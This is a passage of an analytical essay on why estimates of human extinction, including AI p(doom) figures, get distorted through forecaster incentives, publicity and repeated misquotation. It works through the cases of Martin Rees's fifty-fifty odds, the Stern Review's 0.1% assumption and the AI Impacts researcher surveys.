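Estimators are most accountable when they are nearly certain of extinction and give an early date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 99% will look foolish if people are still alive in 2031, while someone who puts it at 10% can point out that they considered survival more likely. A moderately high estimate is therefore safer for the estimator's reputation than an extreme one, and it is still high enough for a headline.

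People who warn of extinction could be rewarded after a disaster, even one that humanity survives. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public tends to judge forecasters only after something terrible has happened, which makes it worthwhile to always predict calamity. They simulated 10,000 events and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all the events, the extremist forecast's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But in the most extreme 5% of cases its average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35), so anyone who looked only at those cases would have picked the wrong forecaster.

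According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a forecaster whose predicted crisis never comes loses nothing because nobody checks, while one whose crisis comes can expect television interviews, contracts and book sales. This incentive could also affect p(doom) estimates, since many definitions of p(doom) include catastrophes with survivors, and even someone who had warned only of extinction would probably get some credit after a serious AI disaster.

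Impatience can inflate forecasts of this kind too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) considers events that have no fixed date, where forecasters get their reward when the event happens. Because an early event brings an early reward, they have a reason to overstate its chance. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening soon and a 10% chance of happening later, and values an early reward 50% more than a late one. Under the Brier score, that person does best by reporting a 36% chance that the event happens, instead of 30%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that people in a forecasting tournament shifted their forecasts as this theory predicts.

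This could affect forecasts of the first major AI accident, or of when AI will reach some level of ability, but it shouldn't affect forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

### Reputation and the pull to the middle

Many estimators care more about what their colleagues think than about headlines. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) shows how this concern can make people hide what they know.

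Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and an economist has private information that points to 6%. The economist trusts both figures equally and so expects 4%. If the economist announces 4%, an audience that assumes the forecast is honest will work out that the private information pointed to 6%. That information will look poor if growth turns out to be about 4%, as the economist thinks it probably will. The economist would look better informed if the audience believed the private information had pointed to 4%. To give that impression, the economist must announce 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

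An audience that understands this trick won't fall for it. But in Ottaviani and Sørensen's account, the economist then can't convince anyone of the exact figure either. The desire to look like a good forecaster makes people worse at forecasting, because they can credibly convey only whether their private information suggested a higher or lower figure.

The theory gives conflicting answers about events that nobody will ever observe. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who cared only about their reputation, and whose forecasts nobody could ever check, would always repeat the common view, because straying from it would only reveal that their information was imprecise. That suggests extinction estimates should cluster. But Marinovic and colleagues also discuss a model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which people know how good their own information is and the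 audience judges them only by what they do. People in this model exaggerate, because boldness looks like a sign of good information.

Concern for reputation could affect different people's estimates in different ways. A junior researcher whose boss thinks extinction talk is silly has good reason to give a low number or none at all. A well-known scientist might seem more insightful by disagreeing with everyone else. Fear of ridicule probably leads more people to stay silent than to change their figures, and if those who stay silent mostly have high estimates, the published ones will be too low.

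The effect of conformity also depends on whose opinion an estimator cares about. Leaders in AI safety have given much higher estimates than AI researchers in general, so someone who wanted to fit in with the safety leaders would be drawn towards a higher number. Conformity can therefore raise some estimates while making those within each group more alike.

### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' predictions about politics and economics for two decades and found that famous experts did worse than unknown ones, which suggests that the media do not reward accuracy. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The study covered some 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, according to an account from Marquette University Law School, and on average the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review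 in the New Yorker, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than their obscure colleagues.

It is less clear that fame itself made the experts less accurate. According to Gardner, in *Clear confident and wrong*, accuracy depended most on how the experts thought. Those with one big idea and great confidence did badly, while those who drew on many sources and admitted mistakes showed modest but real skill. Gardner thinks the media and the public prefer to hear from the confident ones. If so, the famous experts may have been overconfident before they became famous, and the link between fame and inaccuracy would be another selection effect. Testing whether fame makes experts less accurate would require following the same people before and after they become famous.

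Tetlock's results suggest that competition between experts doesn't work well at driving out the bad ones, even for elections and wars, where everyone can see what happened, and it can't work at all for extinction. In a column for Project Syndicate, he sets out the more hopeful view that it should work, because editors would stop calling people who kept getting things wrong.

Editors and readers may instead trust people who were right about something else, such as those who predicted rapid progress in AI when few others did. That is reasonable up to a point, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They studied economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six,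 had the worst overall record. Denrell told the Harvard Business Review in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that this economist's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

People who often make extreme predictions will get more of them right than people who rarely make any, but they will also get many more wrong. Denrell's example is Sung Won Sohn, an economist who was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He based his forecast partly on a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

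Mitchell and Pearce's results from the newspaper's survey suggest that some forecasters gained from making predictions that differed from the others'. Denrell may still be right that the forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, which is why he thought the survey was a good place to study judgement.

A bold prediction that came true is still some evidence in a forecaster's favour, but how much depends on how often the forecaster was wrong, which is harder to find out. Denrell defends Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, because Silver's forecasts were close to what many others were saying. To judge someone who foresaw the rise of AI, it helps to know how many other surprising things they predicted at the time and how many of those happened. Even a very good record on the speed of AI progress wouldn't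 show that the person can judge whether AI will kill everyone.

### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Critics often accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary for Fortune, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies seeking enormous investments must convince people that their technology is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio thinks the warnings help with this, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may also be real.

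In July 2026 Anthropic ran an advertisement that drew on the fear that AI could cause human extinction, as Landymore (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* for the technology site Futurism. It aired during a World Cup quarter-final and opened with a burning house. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if we needed to, and the picture cut to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions".

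The advertisement is the clearest evidence that a company thought it could benefit from the subject, since buying time in a World Cup broadcast is a deliberate decision. But it included no probability, and its message differed from the one Serazio describes. Anthropic invited viewers to trust it because it worries about the dangers, and said little about how powerful its products are. Many people also mocked the advertisement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that he had thought it was satire.

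Most AI advertising doesn't frighten people. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. If warnings of extinction sold AI to ordinary customers, one would expect more commercials to use them. Such warnings might still attract investors or engineers looking for a job, but showing that would require evidence of what they do after hearing one.

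The charge also confuses the claim that a company gains when its staff warn of extinction with the claim that they warn of it in order to gain. A roofer who says your roof will leak stands to make money from the repair, but may sincerely believe it and may well be right. In the publicity model, a person gains if b is above zero, but the estimate is distorted only if the person would have given a different one with b at zero.

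The best evidence on motive comes from people who speak at their own expense. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of September 2026, left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from pushing up its valuation, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). His post on X, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", had more than 150 million views. Coxon may have wanted attention or influence, as most people who post a public warning do, but a wish to enrich Anthropic is a poor explanation for what he did.

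His example is weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, still worked there when he gave the figure of more than 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried. This could be because senior people usually know more about the technology, or because they usually own more of the company.

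The warning may have been bad for business. It could complicate Anthropic's planned sale of shares, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, and Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed it. A company about to sell shares has good reason not to want its staff telling investors that its product might kill them. But a complication may not lead to a loss, and neither a gain nor a loss would settle whether the warning was meant as marketing, since marketing can backfire.

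The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey couldn't become famous for their individual answers, and most of them had no AI company to promote, yet their median estimate was still 5%. Marketing therefore can't explain why so many researchers take extinction seriously. It could still explain why a particular executive says 20% in public instead of 5%. To check, one could compare that figure with what the same executive said in private, or before founding the company.

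## Book titles and jackets: Martin Rees's fifty-fifty odds

A book's cover can carry a more frightening estimate than the careful one its author wrote inside. Publishers write the jacket text and have a strong say in the title, and far more people see those than read the book. This happened in 2003 to the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, whose book was published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He discussed nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, climate change and stranger threats such as self-copying nanomachines. His odds cover all of these together, so they are not a p(doom).

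### What Rees wrote

Rees gave "our present civilisation on earth" odds "no better than 50-50" of lasting until the end of the century. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell (2003) quoted the sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, his review of the book for Times Higher Education. Newsweek also quoted it that summer and kept the word "civilisation".

The noun matters because civilisation could end without humanity dying out. In fact the sentence puts no limit at all on the chance of extinction. Extinction would end civilisation, so

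P(extinction) ≤ P(civilisation ends)

and "no better than 50-50" means that P(civilisation ends) is at least 0.5. A chance of extinction anywhere from 0 to 1 is consistent with both statements. If, say, one collapse in a hundred left no survivors, a 50% chance of collapse would mean a 0.5% chance of extinction.

Rees clarified his view in *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision magazine interview about the book. Asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no, but gave a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewers then called the odds of survival horrendous, he corrected them: "I mean odds of survival of civilization." He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

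This differs slightly from what Rees wrote. A civilisation can suffer a terrible setback and recover, so a setback should be more likely than the end of civilisation, yet Rees gave both about the same odds. He seems to have treated them as one rough idea. People would probably survive either one.

### From civilisation to species

His publishers weren't. Basic Books, which published the American hardback, kept the odds at no better than 50/50 in its trade description of *Our Final Hour* (2003) but applied them to "our species". Heinemann did the same in Britain, in its blurb for the hardback of *Our Final Century* (2003). The following year the American publisher's description of the paperback (2004) gave the odds to "humanity". (The hyphen has since gone missing from the publisher's website, which now offers humanity "a mere 5050 chance".)

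Journalists often made the same substitution. Andrew Walker opened *Prophet of doom?*, an April 2003 BBC profile, by giving the human race a 50/50 chance of surviving another century. Newsweek's *The End is Nigh — Maybe* (2003) quoted Rees on civilisation, but the summary under its headline warned that humankind might not survive. The New York Press review *Smile!* gave the odds for "our civilization" and in the next sentence called them humanity's coin toss.

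Later writers went further. The Economist wrote in a 2019 interview that Rees had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees co-founded at Cambridge, published an excerpt from the interview. Some online reference works also give this version. During the coronavirus pandemic, The National's *Coronavirus recipe for instability says futurist who predicted extinction event* introduced Rees as someone who had predicted a 50% chance of humanity's demise.

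Others correctly applied the odds to civilisation. Brothers Judd, a book review site, lists headlines from the Guardian in 2003 and Scientific American in 2004 that both refer to civilisation. Sean Illing (2018) also wrote "civilization" in an interview for Vox, although the headline on his article applied the odds to humanity.

| Date | Where the odds appeared | What might not survive | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
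| 2003 | Rees's text, as quoted by Tickell | "our present civilisation on earth" | No better than 50-50 |
| 2003 | American hardback description | "our species" | No better than 50/50 |
| 2003 | British hardback blurb | "our species" | Only 50/50 |
| 2003 | BBC profile by Walker | "the human race" | Only 50/50 |
| 2004 | American paperback description | "humanity" | A mere 50-50 |
| 2018 | Text of the Vox interview by Illing | "civilization" | 50-50 |
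| 2019 | The Economist, excerpted by CSER | Humanity (the risk is "human extinction") | Around 50% |

The number hardly changes from row to row, so anyone who checked only the number would conclude that everybody had quoted Rees correctly.

Most of these writers probably didn't mean to exaggerate. In ordinary conversation, "the survival of civilisation" and "the survival of humanity" mean much the same thing, but Rees sees a great difference between them. In his TED talk *Can we prevent the end of the world?* (2014), he compared a disaster that killed 90% of humanity with one that killed everybody. He called the second "incomparably worse" because it would also destroy a future that might last for billions of years, though he said some people would call it 10% worse, going by the body count. Writers who replace "civilisation" with "humanity" therefore attach his even odds to an event that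 he considers both unlikely and much worse than the one he meant.

### The missing question mark

Rees wanted to call his book *Our Final Century?*, but according to *Sir Martin Rees on global warming and other things* (Ito, 2004), his British publishers removed the question mark and his American publishers then changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. The entrepreneur Joi Ito heard this from Rees at a dinner in January 2004 and blogged about it with his permission. Rees told the same story in a TED talk ten years later, adding that Americans like "instant gratification and the reverse".

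Rees may not have resisted the loss of the question mark very hard. In a review of *Our Final Century*, Anthony Campbell (2003) recalled a radio discussion in which Rees agreed that he should perhaps have added one, which sounds more like an author with second thoughts than one whose publisher had overruled him. But he clearly minded, since a reader reported on the book's Goodreads page that he had written the question mark back into her signed copy.

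Without its question mark, the title *Our Final Century* is more alarming than Rees's odds. Someone who sees only the title could reasonably conclude that he expects the end by 2100, when he thought civilisation might have an even chance of surviving the century. Two headline writers restored some of the doubt. The Guardian called its interview "The end of the world as we know it (maybe)", and Newsweek also added a "maybe".

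The British hardback had a question as its subtitle. Campbell gives it as "Will the human race survive the twenty-first century?", as does the philosopher A. C. Grayling in *Apocalypse Now*, his review for the Literary Review. A more striking subtitle, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", also appeared on the British book, but the records conflict about when.

The 50/50 line is certainly the subtitle of the paperback, which the Arrow imprint published in September 2004, because Penguin's page for that edition lists it. But Tickell was already complaining about the line in August 2003, and he gave it as the subtitle of the Heinemann hardback, with the same ISBN as in Campbell's listing. A library catalogue at Texas A&M University instead records the 2003 Heinemann edition under the long American subtitle, which begins "a scientist's warning". Most likely, Heinemann used the 50/50 line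 on a jacket or in publicity but printed something else on the title page, and the paperback later adopted the line as its subtitle.

The paperback also had a better subtitle. A Japanese library record for the 2004 edition gives it as "Will civilisation survive the twenty-first century?", which is much closer to what Rees wrote than the hardback's question about the human race. The charity Books2Africa lists the paperback with both the new subtitle and the slogan, which apparently still referred to the human race.

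### Whether the book set out to scare

Reviewers disagreed about how frightening the book was meant to be. Tickell wrote that the publishers "clearly want to make our hair stand on end", and thought they succeeded up to a point. He doubted the odds because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. Grayling found "no element of scaremongering" in the book and called it lucid and calm.

Tickell and Grayling disagree less than it seems. Tickell objected to the title and subtitle but found the text persuasive, and Grayling was praising the text, which is calm despite the frightening cover. Grayling also handled the odds more carefully than most. He applied them to "humankind", but immediately added that he meant surviving without one or more major catastrophes, which is close to what Rees intended.

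The publishers exaggerated Rees's claim, but it was already alarming. The fifty-fifty odds were his own, and he wanted to worry people. He told Vision that those who thought him ultra-pessimistic were "in denial" about the power that new technology would give to individuals and small groups.

Publishers also used Rees's reputation for calm to promote the book. Heinemann began its blurb by conceding that claims about the end of the world are nothing new, then told readers to take notice because this one came from the Astronomer Royal. The Hay Festival's listing for a 2003 talk by Rees repeated the blurb almost word for word and added that he was known for "his caution and level-headedness". Penguin's Australian page for the paperback includes both the subtitle about a 50/50 threat and a quote from Grayling assuring readers that the book is no diatribe about the end being nigh.

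Surprising claims make bigger news, so fifty-fifty odds from an astronomer known for being careful are more newsworthy than a street preacher's prediction of the apocalypse. A publisher therefore gains by advertising both the odds and the astronomer's carefulness.

### Why a publisher wants a number

Someone browsing in a bookshop may look at a cover for a few seconds, so a publisher has to convey quickly what the book is about and why it matters. A number does both, and "fifty-fifty" is especially useful because everyone knows the odds of a coin toss. It would be more accurate to say that Rees thinks civilisation has at best an even chance of avoiding a disaster on the scale of nuclear war before 2100, and that humanity would probably survive such a disaster, but that is hard to fit under a title.

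"Our species" also saves explanation. A browser may wonder what counts as the end of civilisation, but extinction needs no definition.

Trade publishers usually have the final say over jackets and promotional text, and even an author who cares about the title may give way to the publisher. The publisher also supplies the short description that shops, libraries and festivals need, so its words reach more people than the author's. The same paragraph about the British paperback, which includes the phrase "scenarios from disaster movies, analysed with a serious scientific eye", appears on Penguin's site, in the Japanese library catalogue (which credits it to a book-trade data service) and on the book's page at CSER, the research centre that Rees helped to found.

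A book description can frighten readers without giving them odds they could question. In a longer American description of *Our Final Hour*, the publisher gave no odds but warned that engineered viruses or runaway nanomachines could wipe us out, or that an experiment could "tear the fabric of space itself", which Rees considered extremely improbable.

The paperback description, by contrast, gave the odds and claimed that "unassailable science" supported them. In *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, David Hulme (2017) asked Rees about the basis for the calculation, and Rees replied, "Well, we can't really calculate it". The fifty-fifty figure was a judgement, though the science of viruses and warheads may be solid.

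The book also contained a forecast that people could check. New York Press reported that Rees had bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single case of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people. Covid-19 had killed more than a million by the end of 2020, so whether Rees was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The publishers chose to advertise the fifty-fifty odds, which nobody can check. A million deaths, though appalling, is much less than the end of humanity, and the bet takes longer to explain.

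It is hard to know how many extra copies the book sold because of the fifty-fifty odds. Its American publisher claimed that the argument had "struck a chord with readers, reviewers, and opinion-makers everywhere", but publishers make similar claims about most books.

### What Rees has said since

Rees has kept the fifty-fifty odds but mostly applied them to a milder outcome. At TED in 2014 he spoke of a 50% chance of "a severe setback" to society. In 2017 he told Hulme that the risk of a very severe setback to civilisation by the end of the century was at least 50%, mainly because small groups might misuse powerful technologies, accidentally or deliberately. The next year, in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he called it "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out" but said we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks.

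People still misstate Rees's odds despite his corrections. Rees had corrected Vision magazine's interviewers about the 2003 book, yet Hulme, its publisher, still began his question by saying that Rees gave us a 50-50 chance of making it to the end of the century. Undark introduced its interview by recalling that Rees had once given humanity "only a marginal chance" of surviving, which understates even odds. A podcast summary on CSER's website describes Rees as arguing that human beings have a 50% chance of surviving past 2100.

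Each new book or interview gives editors a reason to print the old odds as if they were new. When Rees published *On the Future* in 2018, Salon (2018) reported, in the present tense, that he "gives" humanity a 50-50 chance. Salon had taken the article from Raw Story, which had drawn on the Vox interview, but Vox had attributed the odds to the 2003 book. In 2022 the New Statesman headed Harry Lambert's interview with Rees "This could be our last century on Earth", which repeats the idea of the 2003 title but restores the doubt with the word "could".

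In November 2026 the website Sciencing published Daniel Yetman's *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving The 21st Century*. The site's tags list someone other than Yetman as the headline's approver and mark the article as "evergreen", editors' term for a story that won't go out of date.

These odds go out of date because they have a fixed deadline. Suppose a constant yearly risk gave civilisation a 50% chance of lasting the 97 years from 2003 to 2100. By late 2026 about 74 years were left, and the chance of lasting them would be 0.5^(74/97), or about 59%. Someone who still says fifty-fifty must think the yearly risk is now about 30% higher than Rees's original odds implied. That might be true, and Rees was still saying "at least" 50% in 2017, but a journalist who simply reprints the 2003 figure hasn't considered it. Because the odds are so rough, being off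 by a few percentage points matters much less than misstating what they refer to.

Rees is also not among those who give AI high odds of killing everyone. According to notes for the podcast Keen On America, which contrast his view with Hinton's, he regards biological threats and the collapse of networks as the most dangerous near-term technological threats.

### Other books, other titles

Authors and publishers disagreed over alarming titles long before 2003. Paul and Anne Ehrlich wanted to call their 1968 book about overpopulation *Population, Resources, and Environment*. Their publisher, Ian Ballantine, preferred *The Population Bomb*, a phrase from a 1954 campaign pamphlet, and the book appeared under Paul's name alone. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), the Ehrlichs called the title perfect from a marketing point of view but complained that it made people think they cared only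 about human numbers. The Ehrlichs' own text was also alarming, and opened with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

The cover of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, does not give his estimate of the risk. The publisher's description warns of catastrophes from which we could never come back, but it gives no odds either. Inside, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, a category broader than extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. That figure is in the last row of a table that also gives about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

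Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Applied to his total of 1 in 6, that gives a range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. The top of that range matches Rees's famous odds, but for a much worse outcome. Ord also assumes that humanity will make some effort to reduce the risks rather than carry on as before.

Ord's number wasn't on the cover of his book, but it still appeared in reviews and interviews, where it became the best-known thing in the book. He had made it easy to remember by comparing it to Russian roulette. The same figure is in his table, with its explanation, whereas Rees's jacket makes a different claim from his text.

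Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, matches the argument of their book, whereas Rees's publishers gave him a title stronger than his text. The title contains no percentage, but it amounts to a probability of about 100% if the condition is met. The introduction specifies that "it" is an artificial superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and today's understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean the claim as hyperbole.

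The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence, so a reader could agree with it and still have a low p(doom). Yudkowsky's own figure of over 95% requires the further belief that governments will probably fail to prevent it from being built. People who remember only "everyone dies" forget the condition, and so miss that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to persuade governments to stop it from being built.

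Some reviewers who shared the authors' worry objected to their certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, thought the arguments were too weak to support such an extreme conclusion. His objection is about whether the authors are right, which is a more useful question than whether they meant what was on the cover.

The British and American publishers again made different choices, this time for the subtitle, which was "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" in the United States and "The Case Against Superintelligent AI" in Britain.

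## How figures change meaning as they are repeated

Rees's publishers changed the meaning of his odds by replacing one noun. A figure's meaning can also change when a writer mistakes an assumption for a finding, attributes survey respondents' views to their whole profession, or copies a number without its deadline or definition. These mistakes are hard to spot because the number often stays the same.

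### The Stern Review's 0.1%

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. To work out how much to spend now on preventing damage later, he had to decide how much the welfare of future people should count. Many economists count it less simply because it comes later. Stern rejected that reason, but he did count future welfare less because a meteorite or a nuclear war might wipe out humanity first. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

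If the yearly risk is r and stays the same, the chance of extinction within n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100). Stern's calculations therefore counted the welfare of people living a hundred years from now about 90% as much as that of people alive today. At 1% a year, it would have counted only 37% as much. The rate had to be small enough not to disregard future generations, but choosing it did not require any measurement.

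Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar et al., 2016) said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. The report repeated the figure in large type on a separate page, calling it an "estimate". It added that, if the figure was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

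In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) traced how the car-crash comparison changed as it was repeated. He thought the word "suggested" was technically accurate but misleading, and the word "estimate" was false. On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic put the comparison in the subtitle of an article and left out the "if".

Other writers then attributed the number to different sources. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* for Fortune, presented it as the Stern Review's own view. The biochemist William Reville, in *Apocalypse soon?* for The Irish Times, credited the 2016 report with the "sobering calculation" that humanity had a 9.5% chance of dying out within a century. HughPickens.com, in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* on the technology forum Slashdot, credited the foundation that had published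 the report, and applied the 0.1% only to climate change and accidental nuclear war.

The outcome also changed, from catastrophe to extinction. Newser's *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash* defined a human extinction event as one that kills at least 10% of people, which was the 2016 report's threshold for a catastrophe. The comparison with car crashes doesn't work with that definition. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, a typical person's yearly chance of dying in one would be 0.01%, about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash (1 in 9,395).

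A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project, the group behind the report, accepted this, published a correction with a link to the critique, and persuaded The Atlantic to change its article. Sandman noticed that The Atlantic's correction contained a new mistake. It described the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is 1%, ten times too high, and would mean a 63% chance over a century.

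Few other people seem to have heard about the correction. Geier's article was still on Fortune's website in April 2026, with the comparison intact. Sandman had written his analysis for a Bloomberg journalist who was working on a story about the mistake. Her editors dropped the story on 17 May because they thought readers had lost interest in the original article, which was less than three weeks old.

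A figure may change meaning even when a writer describes it correctly. In Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian called Stern's 0.1% an assumption, but still concluded that, according to "the best current estimates", death in an existential catastrophe was more likely than death in a car accident. They also had other figures in mind, including a 2008 survey of experts that put the chance of extinction this century at 19%, and Rees's fifty-fifty odds for civilisation, but the comparison with car accidents came from Stern's assumption.

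Sandman gives an earlier example of the same mistake. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer model, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News outlets widely reported this as the CDC's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

Sandman was forgiving about the extinction figure because he thought the report's main argument held without it. The argument was that it makes sense to take precautions against unlikely global disasters, just as people wear seat belts they will probably never need. That seems right, but if the argument didn't need the number, the number mainly served to attract attention, and The Atlantic might well not have covered the report without it.

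### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. One question asked them to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered this question, 48% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%.

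AI Impacts also put two questions specifically about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to smaller, randomly chosen groups. The median was 5% for one question, which got 149 answers, and 10% for the other, which got 162.

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, gave a widely watched talk about the dangers of AI. They told the audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. They were more careful in a New York Times essay that month, written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, where they referred to half of "those surveyed" and mentioned disempowerment. But they implied that more than 700 people had answered the question, when fewer than a quarter of them had.

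Going from "half of those who answered" to "half of AI researchers" requires an assumption about the 3,533 people who didn't reply. Suppose that 48% of the 738 who answered, or about 354 people, gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone AI Impacts contacted would then be 8% if none of the others would have done so and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is at all likely, but if the people who didn't reply were half as likely to give such a high answer, the overall share would still fall to about 28%.

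Some critics complained that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. Half of 162 is just 81 people, but the objection is weak because AI Impacts chose at random who saw each question. Those 162 people should therefore be fairly representative of everyone who took the survey, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A bigger sample would reduce that error, but it wouldn't help if worried researchers were more willing to take part.

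Katja Grace addresses this possibility in the AI Impacts FAQ, mostly using data from the similar 2023 survey. Only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up. AI safety researchers may well have been more eager to take part, but only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate made the results less alarming.

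Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of refusals, a figure she thinks is probably too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for example, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were asked from the perspective of people worried about doom. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. Her reason had nothing to do with extinction, but she suspects that busy senior people are less likely to reply.

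Grace's reply convincingly defends her main claim, that the typical researcher gives a probability of at least 5%. It gives less support to the claim that half give at least 10%. Because many people round their answers to 5% or 10%, a modest bias could change that share from 48% to 40% without moving the median from 5%.

Dietterich also objected that some of the questions assumed machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher expects. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster if such machines exist, and a 50% chance that they ever will, should give only 5% overall. Quoting the 48% without the assumption therefore makes researchers sound more worried than they are.

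The opposite mistake is to read a median of 5% as meaning that 5% of researchers are worried. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns readers against this. If five people in a hundred were certain of disaster and the rest thought it impossible, 5% of the group would be worried, but the median would be zero. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, and 9% gave them at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. (On average, though, respondents gave good outcomes 50% and bad ones 31%, which few people quote.)

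Headlines about the 2023 survey presented its median as a joint finding by researchers, which it was not. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began by announcing a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median on the question about losing control was 10%. Gizmodo also understated researchers' concern by reporting that about half of the optimists saw a "non-zero" possibility of extinction. Grace and her colleagues had written that about half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

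### Deadlines and outcomes

Even people who criticise extinction estimates can misquote them. In September 2026 Shendruk correctly quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", but a few paragraphs later described it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and if the risk is steady, 10% over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030. Shendruk may have read "the next decade" as the rest of the 2020s. She was arguing that the number was meaningless, so she had no obvious reason to make it scarier, though the mistake does make Hubinger's claim look less plausible.

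Dario Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this figure alongside Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, as evidence that leading figures had long shared Hubinger's view. But things could go really, really badly without humans going extinct, for example if AI helped a dictator take over a large country. Axios did explain that "doom" covers several kinds of catastrophe. In an explainer for Axios the same day, Scribner gave Amodei's estimate as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which matches an older remark about something going wrong on the scale of civilisation. Axios therefore published two figures for Amodei that day, neither of them clearly an estimate of extinction.

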